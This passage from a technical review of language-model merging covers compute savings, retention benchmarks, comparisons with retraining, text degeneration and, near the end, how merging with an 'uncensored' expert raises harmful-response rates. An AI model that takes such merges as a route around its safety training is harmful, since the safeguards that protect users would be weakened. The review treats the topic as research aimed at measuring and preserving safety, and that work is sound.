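| Testing 20 settings | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1/150 |
| Training five experts on 200 million tokens each | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

The saving depends on keeping the search small. Testing 3,000 settings costs as much as retraining. If the firm gave each of the five experts its own coefficient and tried every combination of ten values, it would have to test 100,000 settings, which would cost 33 times as much as retraining. This is why developers usually give all the experts one shared coefficient, as He and colleagues explain.

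Operation counts also overstate the time that merging saves. A model processes all the tokens of a training example at once, but when a test requires a written answer, it generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity unused. Yang and colleagues, who described merging as a restricted search, report that for language models, gradient descent on the validation data took less time than searching for merging coefficients, because the search has to generate new answers for every setting. They ran gradient descent on a small set of examples, so the result does not mean that retraining on a billion tokens would be faster than a search.

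Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters in roughly 20 hours on four H100 chips, which would cost $240 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A firm that already has the data would save little money by avoiding one such run. The saving matters more for much larger models, or for a developer who needs many different combinations of skills.

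### The cost of making the experts

The calculation so far leaves out the compute needed to train the experts. If the firm first has to train five experts on 200 million tokens each, it uses 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations before it can merge anything, exactly as many as retraining would take. The "minimal cost" that Song and Zheng promise covers only the merge.

Zhu and colleagues trained one expert model on 268,000 problems to write code and another on 417,000 examples to summarise code, going through each dataset twice. They also trained a single model on all 685,000 examples, also twice. Merging the experts saved no training, because together they had processed as much data as the single model. Zhu and colleagues list lower training costs among the advantages of merging, but this is true only for developers who already have the experts.

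Reusing experts across several merges saves compute. There are ten ways to choose three skills from five. If ten customers each want a different combination, retraining a separate model for each on 600 million tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the five experts once, then merging and testing ten times, takes 5.1 × 10¹⁹, less than a fifth as many.

Merging also has an advantage when the firm adds a sixth skill later. Training a new expert on 200 million tokens and running 20 tests costs about a sixth as much as retraining from the base model on all 1.2 billion tokens. The firm could also continue training its existing multi-task model on the new data alone for about the same cost as the new expert, which reduces merging's advantage. However, the model might then forget some of what it had learned.

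Separate training can even take more compute than joint training. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. It reports that training on all five domains together reached comparable performance with 58.3% of the compute used to train the experts separately.

Developers may also need to train experts for longer than usual if they intend to merge them. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained experts in five domains on models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, saving versions from 25% to 500% of the training length that gave the lowest validation loss. Plain averaging got sharply worse when the experts had trained for too long. Methods that discard part of each task vector worked best with experts trained well past the point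 of lowest validation loss. A firm that trains its own experts can choose a training length that suits its merging method, though longer training costs more. If it downloads them instead, it has to accept the length their developers chose, but may get better results by choosing a merging method that suits that length.

Some developers use merging to make retraining itself cheaper. Choosing the proportions of a data mixture normally means training a trial model on each candidate. *MergeMix* (2026) instead trains one expert per domain on a small amount of data, merges the experts in different proportions, and uses the merged models' scores to predict which mixture will work. With K experts and M merged candidates, the cost is

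K × (tokens per expert) × (training cost per token) + M × (cost of one evaluation).

This formula omits the merge because it takes negligible compute. The claimed hundredfold saving comes from comparing four experts trained on 5 billion tokens each (20 billion in total) with ten trial runs of 200 billion tokens each (2 trillion in total). Most of the saving comes from making each run 40 times shorter. It applies only to the search for a mixture, since the developer still has to train the final model. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* reports that its hybrid method, which alternates between training on mixtures and merging, gives consistently better results than using merges only to pick a single mixture.

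### Merging without pooling the data

Merging can combine the skills of several models even when their training data can't be pooled. Hospital records may be too private to share, a publisher may have licensed its texts for only one project, or the developer of a downloaded fine-tuned model may have deleted the data.

An expert is also easy to remove. If the licence for the medical data expires, the firm can compute the merge again without the medical expert, and nothing learned from that data goes into the new weights. In a model retrained on mixed data, the medical examples influenced every later update, so the firm would have to train it again without them or use approximate methods to remove their influence.

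Removing one expert can still affect the others. When three experts change a weight by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, TIES uses −0.5. Without the third expert, it uses 0.1, which moves the weight in the opposite direction. After adding or removing an expert, the firm would need to retest every remaining skill, and the old merging coefficient might no longer be a good choice.

The firm also needs some data to choose the settings. He and colleagues tuned on public substitutes because most of their tests had no separate validation set. For mathematics, they used science and technology questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For safety, they used WildJailbreak, which had also supplied training examples for the safety expert, so the tuning was not fully independent of the training. Public substitutes are easy to find for general skills, but the firm is unlikely to find one for its own customer-service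 transcripts. If it has lost the transcripts as well, it can only guess at the settings or write new test questions.

Sharing weights instead of data can still expose private information, because language models memorise some of their training text and someone who has the weights can sometimes make a model reproduce it. An attacker who has both an expert and its base model can also look for text that becomes much more probable after fine-tuning, which may well resemble the fine-tuning data. Hospitals that exchange experts instead of records may therefore reveal details of their patients to each other.

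Merging shrinks each expert's weight changes but does not guarantee that the memorised text is gone. Stronger protection has to come from how the experts are trained. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise to the updates so that no single record can influence the weights much. This usually lowers quality somewhat.

### Retention and running time in MergeBench

Any savings in computation or data from merging must be weighed against the performance it loses. He et al. fine-tuned eight base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters separately for mathematics, coding, following instructions, understanding several languages, and safety. This produced 40 experts, five to merge for each base model. The table gives each method's mean retention over all tasks and base models, and the number of settings that had to be tested.

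| Method | Mean retention | Settings tested | Running time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted merging | 83.0% | 0 | Memory close to full fine-tuning |
| DARE | 83.1% | 30 | Among the two longest |
| Plain averaging | 83.1% | 0 | Shortest |
| TIES | 84.8% | 30 | Among the two longest |
| RegMean | 86.9% | 5 | Moderate |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2% | 10 | Moderate |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6% | 35 | Moderate |
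| Localize-and-Stitch without data | 89.1% | 5 | Moderate tuning time |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7% | 0 | Short, but memory close to full fine-tuning |

Consensus task arithmetic keeps only the weight changes that matter to at least two tasks. Localize-and-Stitch adds to the base model only the small part of each task vector responsible for the skill. It finds these parts by training a mask, so it is not strictly training-free. A version that needs no data keeps the largest entries of each vector instead, and scored only 0.6 points lower. Some of MergeBench's researchers also developed Localize-and-Stitch, so an independent test would be useful.

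He et al. measured running times on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, including both merging and tuning the merge settings. More tuning did not reliably improve results. Testing 30 settings for TIES gained 1.7 points over plain averaging, which needed no tests, while testing ten for task arithmetic gained 4.1 points. They recommend starting with plain averaging and trying task arithmetic or Localize-and-Stitch if suitable data are available.

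Retention varied widely between base models, which the overall means don't show. On the pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama, it ranged from 57.0% for plain averaging to 80.7% for RegMean. In He and colleagues' table, only 6 of the 18 scores for the larger pretrained models are above 90%, although they write that merges of these models consistently recovered over 90% of the experts' performance. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch scored above 90%, and the other methods scored between 78.7% and 84.8%.

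Retention was higher when the experts came from instruction-tuned base models, which had already learned to follow requests. It reached 106.5% on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, meaning the merged model did better on average than the experts. He and colleagues suggest that such experts stay closer together because they share more of their training. Another possible explanation is that an instruction-tuned model can do many of the tasks before further fine-tuning, so a merge that added almost nothing could still score high on retention.

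### When retraining still wins

The multi-task models that He and colleagues trained on the combined data generally beat the merged models on the five domains. The published score tables leave out the multi-task models, so they don't show the exact gap.

Zhu and colleagues compared retraining on mixed data with four merging methods, using two families of coding models at two sizes. The methods were plain averaging, TIES, DARE and DELLA, a variant of DARE that selects which entries to drop partly by their size. The table shows the average change from the experts' scores across four code-writing tests and four measures of summary quality.

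| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on mixed data | −1.26% | −2.57% | −0.17% |
| Plain averaging | −7.19% | −4.51% | −2.35% |
| TIES | −10.40% | −3.01% | −2.27% |
| DARE | −7.11% | −4.41% | −0.01% |
| DELLA | −27.64% | −2.08% | −3.63% |

Retraining easily beat merging on the small Qwen model, and Zhu and colleagues report the same for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their evidence for concluding that merging is the better choice at 7 billion parameters is thin. On each of the larger models, only one of the four merging methods beat retraining, and it was a different method each time. DELLA was the best merge on Qwen and the worst on DeepSeek. A developer who had to use one merging method for both models would have lost at least 2.2% on average, compared with 1.4% for retraining.

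The winning margins are also small, at 0.49 and 0.16 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the best merged Qwen model and the retrained one both scored 90.2%, and the expert solved one more problem than either. The abstract gives a score of 92.7% for a merged Qwen model, but no merged model in the results table scores that high.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of size. In the small models, the two tasks' changes to the weights were strongly correlated, which suggests that the tasks were competing for the same weights. The correlation was much lower in the larger models. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only two tasks and four base models, but it fits the higher retention that He and colleagues found for larger pretrained models.

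Training on several tasks together can also help when learning one task improves performance on another. *To Mix or To Merge* found little interference between its five domains and gains from training on the reasoning-heavy ones together. The merged models mostly kept the skills of the separate experts, while joint training produced new ways of solving problems. However, merging better preserved the models' ability to check their own intermediate steps. When the two methods score similarly, a firm that cares about the reasoning as well as the final answer may still have reason to prefer one.

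Merging performs best relative to retraining when the goals conflict. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to make two chat models more helpful, honest and harmless at the same time. They sorted ten collections of preference judgements, most of them made by GPT-4 Turbo, into five groups and trained one expert on each group using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. They compared three ways of mixing the data with twelve existing merging methods and a new one of their own. They scored each method by its average percentage gain over the original chat model on the three goals.

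| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Worst existing merge | +0.49% | −0.26% |
| Best existing merge | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| The researchers' new merging method | +14.97% | +3.36% |
| Existing merges that beat the best mixture | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

By these figures, only one existing merging method, based on singular vectors, beat the best mixture on both models. The published result for the Llama mixture may be too high, though, because its averages do not match the individual test scores beside them, which give a gain of about 8.8%. Six of the twelve existing merges would beat that, so even then a developer who picked a merging method at random would have had no better than an even chance of beating the best mixture.

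The gains on Llama also came mostly from reducing over-refusal. The original model refused a large majority of the harmless requests in one test, and the best existing merge raised the score on that test from 27.0 to 67.8, compared with 50.1 for the best mixture. But in a second test, the merged model gave unsafe answers to 10.6% of the prompts, up from 8.8% for the original model, while the best mixture reduced the rate to 7.9%. Harmlessness, which averages the two tests, still contributed 11 of the merge's 13 points because the improvement in over-refusal was much larger than the increase in unsafe answers.

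On Mistral, the same merging method cut unsafe answers from 21.9% to 16.8%, compared with 18.2% for the best mixture, and also reduced over-refusal. However, the merged model lost more honesty than the mixture did, measured by how often answers contained false claims.

Yang and colleagues also tested adding new data in stages. Training the Llama model on three groups of data in succession gave a gain of 12.2%, compared with 13.5% for the best existing merging method in the same setting. On Mistral, the gains were 0.4% and 0.5%. Continued training came close to merging on both models, which weakens the argument that merging is the obvious way to add a skill later. Yang and colleagues' own method did better than either, with gains of 14.6% on Llama and 2.8% on Mistral.

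Retraining can weaken abilities that tests on the target tasks don't measure. He and colleagues gave their models general tests unrelated to the five domains, including reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation from French, and the multi-task models often lost more of the base model's ability than the merged models did. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights, which merging keeps closer to those of the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that retraining on mixed data changed the weights more than merging did in all four of their models, although the merging method DELLA changed them almost as much.

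Merged models also lose some general ability. Across all eight base models, they kept between 85.7% and 91.7% of the original performance on these general tests, depending on the method. The worst losses were on the larger pretrained models, where some merges kept less than 70%. Size alone may not be the cause, because He and colleagues had fine-tuned their larger models at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones.

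## Controlled tests of multi-task performance

One team produced all the experts in MergeBench and gave each a clearly defined domain. Hitit and colleagues tested the less orderly collection that a firm would get by downloading its experts. They used twelve public experts from Hugging Face for each of four base models: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The experts for the smaller Llama included five from MergeBench, a model for smart-home control, one that evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, and one whose developer had removed its refusals.

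### Merging public experts at random

Hitit and colleagues merged 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or all 12 experts. For each size below 12, they drew 15 random subsets and gave every method the same ones, so that no method got easier subsets. They scored the results on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of science, medicine, common sense and reasoning.

Three of the six methods were task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock. The other three work on singular vectors. TSV-Merge keeps each expert's strongest directions and makes them perpendicular before adding them. Iso-C adds the task vectors first, then gives every direction in the sum the same strength. Subspace boosting strengthens only the weaker directions and can be applied after either task arithmetic or TIES. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

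| | 2 experts | 6 experts | 12 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with subspace boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only 12 of the 48 experts beat their base model, and the average expert scored 1.11 points below it. Even so, every task arithmetic merge of six or more experts beat its base model, although the average gain stayed below one point on three of the four base models. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the merges overlap. Any two subsets of ten experts out of twelve share at least eight, so the 15 merges of that size are nearly repeats of one another.

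Subspace boosting did slightly better than plain task arithmetic with all twelve experts but much worse with two. Its average with TIES depends on the larger Qwen model, where the published gains almost exactly match those of task arithmetic at every merge size, possibly because of an error in the table. On the other three base models, the gain with twelve experts was between 0.20 and 0.26 points.

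### Base model or best expert

Beating the base model is a weak test of merging, because a firm with twelve experts could deploy the best one instead. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, task arithmetic did not beat the best expert. Merges of two experts averaged 1.76 points below it, and the merge of all twelve was 0.58 points below. Hitit and colleagues report that on the other three base models, merges of four or more experts beat the best expert on average.

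Their figures contradict this for at least one model. The expert they list as the best for the smaller Qwen scored 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, yet three of the twelve experts beat the base model. In the same comparison, between 17% and 75% of the individual experts outscored the listed best, depending on the base model, so the listed expert cannot have been the best in any of the four collections. For the larger Llama, the merges therefore trailed the true best expert by more than the published gaps. For the other three base models, the comparison doesn't show whether merging beat the best expert.

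### Averaged or summed task vectors

Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by λ, which they set to 1. As written, this adds all twelve task vectors in full. But they left on a normalisation setting in their merging software that, with equal weights, divides the sum by the number of experts, so the method that did best was plain averaging.

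This also explains why the coefficient λ seemed not to matter. Accuracy hardly changed as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, but it had fallen sharply at 10. Dividing by twelve converts these values to the usual convention, giving a flat range of about 0.008 to 0.16 and a harmful value of 0.83. The common default of 0.4 would be 4.8 on the original scale, well beyond the flat range. Without normalisation, accuracy dropped quickly as λ increased.

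The task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. If n perpendicular vectors each have length l, then

length of their average = l / √n, and length of their sum = l × √n.

For twelve experts, the average is 0.29 times as long as one task vector, and the sum is 3.46 times as long. The winning merge therefore changed the model's weights less than a third as much as fine-tuning a typical expert did. Fine-tuning had slightly damaged the general ability of most experts, and averaging may have reduced the damage specific to each one while keeping the small improvements they shared.

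The difference in length also makes the comparison with Iso-C doubtful. A matrix's squared length is the sum of its squared singular values. Iso-C replaces each of the r singular values with their mean, which gives a squared length of (sum of the values)²/r. This is never larger than the original, so Iso-C should not move a model further from the base model than the merge it starts from. Yet the Iso-C models often lay between 100 and 300 units from the base model, or further, while task arithmetic models generally stayed within 50. Iso-C probably started from the sum of the experts' changes, not their average. Hitit and colleagues published no test of smaller coefficients for Iso-C or TSV-Merge, so the poor scores may come from adding too much of every expert rather than from how the methods treat directions.

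They did test smaller coefficients for TIES. Accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient λ rose, so they chose 0.1, the lowest value they had tried. This was the tested setting closest to not merging, so TIES contributed little. They also ran these tests on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which may inflate the scores of the methods they tuned.

### Experts with separate tasks

Fu and colleagues trained their own experts on medical tasks that differed in language or format, and merged them in pairs. The table shows accuracy when they merged an expert on English medical exams with one on Chinese medical exams, both fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

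| | English exam | Chinese exam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.4% | 74.6% |
| English expert | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| Chinese expert | 54.5% | 88.6% |
| Plain averaging | 59.6% | 88.7% |
| TIES | 59.1% | 88.8% |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 60.2% | 89.1% |

Even plain averaging preserved the full skill of both experts. The score differences are too small to rank the methods, because the English test has only 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. Training on English exams alone also raised the Chinese score by nine points, so the two experts had learned some of the same things.

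Fu and colleagues then merged experts trained on tasks that differed in both language and format, such as exams in English and patients' questions in Chinese. The averaged model kept 99% of the exam expert's score. On the patients' questions, its wording matched the reference answers slightly more closely than the other expert's did.

Their merge with a mathematics expert is better evidence that distinct skills can coexist in one model. They began with two medical models from Hugging Face. The stronger one scored 64.3% on the English exam and 93.0% on a test based on PubMed, a database of medical research, but only 15.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model scored 66.0% on GSM8K, so fine-tuning had removed most of its mathematical skill. Merging the two medical models raised the GSM8K score to 56.6%. Adding an expert that scored 79.0% on GSM8K produced a model that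 scored 63.7% on the exam, 91.7% on the PubMed test and 77.5% on GSM8K. On each test, this model retained at least 98% of the best expert's score.

The result came from tuning each merge on task scores, both for the whole model and layer by layer, but the special steps may not have been essential. When Fu and colleagues removed all of them in the test with two exam experts, the average improvement over the base model fell only from 18.4% to 17.5%, so most of the improvement came from adding two compatible task vectors.

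Hitit and colleagues also tested a more orderly collection of three mathematics experts and three medical experts for each Qwen model. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores as merging only the three from the relevant domain, apart from larger gaps for some singular-vector methods on the smaller model. They conclude that the disorder of the random collections caused the weak results in their main experiment. However, they compared the merges only with each other, not with the individual experts. The scores would also be similar if averaging had kept every merge close to the base model and lost most of the experts' specialised skill.

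The models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, first posted in 2024, had already examined merging with models of up to 64 billion parameters. That study used Google's proprietary PaLM models, so outside researchers cannot repeat its merges. Hitit and colleagues chose widely used open models instead.

### How long to train the experts

A developer who trains experts for a merge can also make them easier to combine by choosing how long to train them, though the best length depends on the merging method. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained experts for five times the length that gave the lowest validation loss, plain averaging lost 14 to 23 percentage points across mathematics, coding, instruction following and multilingual understanding, and up to 45 points on mathematics alone. TIES did best with experts trained for 1.5 to 5 times the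 lowest-loss length, depending on model size, and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging at the usual stopping point.

Kozodoi and colleagues explain this by splitting a merged model's error into bias, the error that remains in the experts' average prediction, and variance, which reflects how much the experts differ. Longer training reduces bias but increases variance. TIES can remove some of the extra variance by discarding small or conflicting changes, whereas plain averaging keeps all of them. The loss barriers along straight lines between pairs of experts grew with training but stayed below 0.35, so even the overtrained experts probably remained in the same broad region of weight space.

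Kozodoi and colleagues' advice to overtrain experts for TIES conflicts with earlier evidence. In 2025, Horoi and colleagues tested CLIP and T5, an older language model, and found that overtraining made merges worse, including under TIES and DARE. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that their own models were larger and that their adapters had a higher rank, and a higher rank had also reduced the harm in the earlier experiments. Their results come from one model family and one training recipe, with a learning rate that never decayed. A developer using another recipe would need to save several versions of each expert and test them in the merge.

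### Reinforcement learning makes smaller changes

The kind of training also matters. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of experts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama on five tasks: mathematics, coding, instruction following, logical puzzles and document ranking. One set learned by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of answers in a fixed dataset. The other learned by reinforcement learning, using answers the model wrote itself. They merged the experts in pairs and averaged each task's scores over the four pairs that included its expert. The table shows retention under TIES.

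| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92% | 98% |
| Coding | 96% | 98% |
| Instruction following | 74% | 100% |
| Logical puzzles | 42% | 76% |
| Ranking | 97% | 95% |
| Mean | 80% | 93% |

The advantage of reinforcement learning is larger than the published averages suggest. Ren and colleagues report a mean score of 61.5% for the supervised experts, but those experts' five task scores average 65.1%, so they lost more in merging than the paper reports. The advantage also held for two other reinforcement learning algorithms and for base models with 3 and 24 billion parameters. However, merges of only two experts still lost about a quarter of the puzzle skill, which is not apparent from the mean of 93%.

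One likely reason is the size of the weight changes. For mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave a length of 2.36, so much of the reduction comes from using text that the model already tends to produce. Developers who prefer supervised fine-tuning might get some of the same benefit by choosing their training data this way.

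Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning reduces its own updates as the model improves. Each update is scaled by the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward. They prove that

mean absolute advantage ≤ √(variance of the reward).

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model succeeds with probability p, the advantage is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. Its mean absolute value is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to about 0.02 when p is 0.99. GRPO, the algorithm in the main experiment, divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, so the mean absolute value becomes 2√(p(1 − p)) and falls only from 1 to about 0.2. In both cases the updates shrink only if the model becomes consistent, so a model that stays at a 50% success rate keeps receiving advantages of the same size.

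Direction may also matter. Moving a supervised expert's weights towards the merged model lowered its score noticeably, but a random move of the same length hardly did. The reinforcement-trained experts withstood both moves. Ren and colleagues infer that these experts' weight changes do not conflict with other tasks. However, each test based the length of the move on the expert's own distance from the merged model. That distance would tend to be shorter for experts with small task vectors, so small task vectors could explain some of this stability.

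### Sequential alignment

Most merging methods treat layers separately, although each layer's output becomes the next one's input. If merging distorts the output of an early layer, later layers receive inputs that they did not receive in any of the fine-tuned models. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that corrects for this by merging the components in the order the model uses them.

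The method first runs example texts from each task through that task's expert and through the partly merged model. For a simple linear layer, let Xₜ be the inputs that the layer receives inside expert t, and X̂ₜ the inputs it receives in the partly merged model. The method picks the new weights W to minimise the average over all experts of

‖X̂ₜW − XₜWₜ‖² + a penalty for moving away from Wₜ,

where Wₜ is the expert's own weight matrix. The layer thus learns to give roughly the expert's output even when its inputs are slightly wrong. The problem has an exact solution, so no gradient updates are necessary. The penalty prevents the method from fitting the few examples too closely.

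Maurya and colleagues also merge some pairs of attention matrices as a product. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the query and key matrices affect this only through their product. If two models have the same product, but one has query weights three times as large and key weights a third as large, averaging the matrices separately makes the product a third too large. The mismatch should be much smaller for experts with a common base model, and a factor of 1.1 instead of 3 gives an error of only 0.2%. In their tests on image models, processing the layers in order accounted for most of the improvement. For Llama, which encodes word positions in a way that complicates the query-key product, they merged only the other pair of attention matrices as a product.

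They merged three Llama 2 experts with 7 billion parameters each, trained for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Their method retained 89%, 85% and 87% of the experts' respective scores, compared with 90%, 48% and 65% for task arithmetic. RegMean++, the strongest existing method, retained 85%, 89% and 82%. It extends RegMean by also allowing for errors from earlier layers. The new method had a higher average than RegMean++ but solved two fewer of the coding test's 164 problems. Wider attention heads raised the average further but made the merged model use more memory and computation than a single expert.

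The sequential method needs calibration data, which means representative example inputs for each task. Maurya and colleagues took 256 examples per task from the original training sets. The examples don't need correct answers, so the firm could use real customer questions without labeling them. For the medical expert model it downloaded, the firm would have to find substitute examples, and results may suffer if these differ from the questions users ask.

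### Why the rankings disagree

The next table compares the same methods across three of these studies. The first column gives the change from the base model in percentage points, and the others give mean retention.

| | Hitit and colleagues, twelve mixed experts | Maurya and colleagues, three experts | Ren and colleagues, supervised pairs | Ren and colleagues, reinforcement pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
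| Plain averaging | +1.02 | 59% | 77% | 85% |
| Task arithmetic | no exact figure given | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| TIES | +0.13 | 63% | 80% | 93% |
| DARE with TIES | not tested | not tested | 80% | 94% |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| Iso-C | −5.36 | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| RegMean++ | not tested | 85% | not tested | not tested |
| Sequential alignment | not tested | 87% | not tested | not tested |

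Plain averaging ranks first in the first column and last in every other. Iso-C is worst in the first column but beats averaging, task arithmetic and TIES in the second. The columns measure different things. A merged model that stays close to the base model can score well on general tests, but it cannot keep much of a coding expert's skill if the base model could hardly code. In Maurya and colleagues' test, the pretrained Llama 2 solved none of the coding problems, so the merged model's coding ability had to come from the experts. MergeBench, by He and colleagues, also measured retention, and averaging came near the bottom there too.

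This difference in baseline also reverses the effect of adding experts. In Hitit and colleagues' study, averaging more experts raised scores relative to the base model. When Maurya and colleagues averaged CLIP experts on image tasks, accuracy fell from 66.3% with eight experts to 61.1% with twenty, while the individual experts stayed at around 90%. Averaging more experts dilutes both their flaws and their skills. Sequential alignment's accuracy fell by fewer points, from 84.9% to 80.1%, and its lead over RegMean++ grew from 0.6 to 5.5 points.

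The coefficient can matter more than the method's name. In the Llama 2 test, Maurya and colleagues gave task arithmetic a coefficient of 0.5. If they applied it to the sum of the task vectors, as in the original definition, the only difference between their merge and the average of the three experts is that theirs adds half of each task vector instead of a third. This change raised the mathematics score from 40.1% to 59.0% and lowered the coding score from 18.3% to 15.9%. Hitit and colleagues would have had to set λ to 6 to add half of each of their twelve experts' task vectors.

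Finally, merging harms some experts more than others. Fu and colleagues' experts learned related medical tasks and improved each other's scores, so almost any method worked. Merging Ren and colleagues' puzzle experts with just one other expert could badly damage their puzzle skill. For separate skills, the evidence favours methods that use example inputs, but only one study tests the newest of these on a large language model. Among methods that need no examples, task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient is a reasonable starting point, and none of the more complicated methods beats it consistently.

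### What benchmark averages miss

Benchmarks also differ from deployment in ways that affect every method. Hitit and colleagues tested their models without the chat format that developers normally wrap around a user's message. Their benchmarks also left out many of the experts' specialities. The experts for the larger Llama included Japanese and Italian ones, for example, but a merge could have lost all of their additional skill in those languages and scored just as well. Multiple-choice tests also measure little of a model's ability to write a coherent page.

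Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found a failure of this kind in merges meant to bring a model closer to human preferences. Such merges often combine two versions of one chat model:

merged weights = θ₁ + λ × (θ₂ − θ₁)

A λ between 0 and 1 interpolates between the two versions, while a λ above 1 extrapolates past the second to try to strengthen whatever its training improved. Qing and colleagues tested both approaches on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES. They found that merging could cause localised text degeneration even when overall performance seemed to improve.

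*CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of models' responses, defines text degeneration as output with faults such as excessive repetition, incoherence or sudden verbosity, often continuing until it reaches the length limit. A rare fault barely affects an average score. If it spoiled one answer in 200, the score would fall by at most half a point, and a small gain elsewhere could easily hide the loss. At that rate, a customer-service system that writes 10,000 answers a day would send out 50 broken ones.

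Better results from another alignment merge do not contradict this. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had badly harmed calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and merging was an effective way to recover it. On the Gemma 3 models, the benefits grew with model size, but they were measured on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. A model could improve on that exam and still sometimes repeat itself in longer answers.

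*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) warns more generally that developers may rely on unstable merged models because their outputs look better. It recommends comparing a merged model's internal representations, as well as its scores, with those of its parents. To check for text degeneration, the firm can more simply generate several answers to each prompt and count the degenerate ones. *CASTILLO* did this with ten answers per prompt and found degenerate ones from 11 of the 13 ordinary models it tested, so the firm should run the same prompts through its base model and its experts too. A merged model that repeats itself may have inherited the fault from one of them.

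## Controlled tests of what happens to safety

An average score can hide occasional dangerous answers as well as broken ones, so researchers have to test safety separately. Merging can damage safety in three ways. An expert that already gives harmful answers can pass this behaviour on to the merged model. Mixing safety-trained weights with weights that lack this training can weaken its effect. One safety behaviour can also overwrite another, for example when a model that used to judge how dangerous a question is starts refusing it instead. The firm can avoid the first problem by leaving out the harmful expert, but that will not help if all its experts are safe and the merge itself does the damage.

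### Experts that were unsafe before the merge

Later papers usually cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024). Hammoud and colleagues merged expert language models using several popular methods and tested the merged models for safety as well as skill. The merged models acquired the experts' knowledge, but also unsafe behaviour from the experts that had it. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), Hammoud and colleagues tested safety by giving the models a fixed set of harmful prompts and classifying the responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text.

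Later papers disagree about what Hammoud and colleagues found. *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a merging method meant to preserve safety, cites the study as evidence that a merged model can be misaligned even when every component is safe. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, and Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, cite it only as evidence that one misaligned model can make the merged model misaligned. Hammoud and colleagues' tables support the second reading, because some of their experts were unsafe before merging. The study therefore shows that merging can pass on misalignment, but not that merging safe models can cause it.

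Hammoud and colleagues addressed the problem by treating safety as one more skill. If the examples used to choose the merging coefficients cover only mathematics and medicine, the search does not favor merges that still refuse harmful requests. The team generated synthetic safety data and synthetic examples from each expert's domain, then used both to guide the search. The resulting models did well on safety and in the experts' domains.

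This remedy can only draw on behaviour that some of the models already have. If the base model and every expert answer harmful requests, changing the proportions is unlikely to produce a model that refuses them. Ma and colleagues also point out that the developer must repeat the optimisation for every new merge.

Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled test of inheritance. They added one of two task vectors to each of three instruction-tuned base models. One vector came from a harmless mathematics expert and the other from an "uncensored" expert whose developer had removed its refusals. Using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, they produced 120 merged models. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two separate classifiers labelled it unsafe.

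| Base model | Harmful-response rate of the base model | With the mathematics expert | With the uncensored expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20% | below the base model, lowest 9% | rises to 61% |
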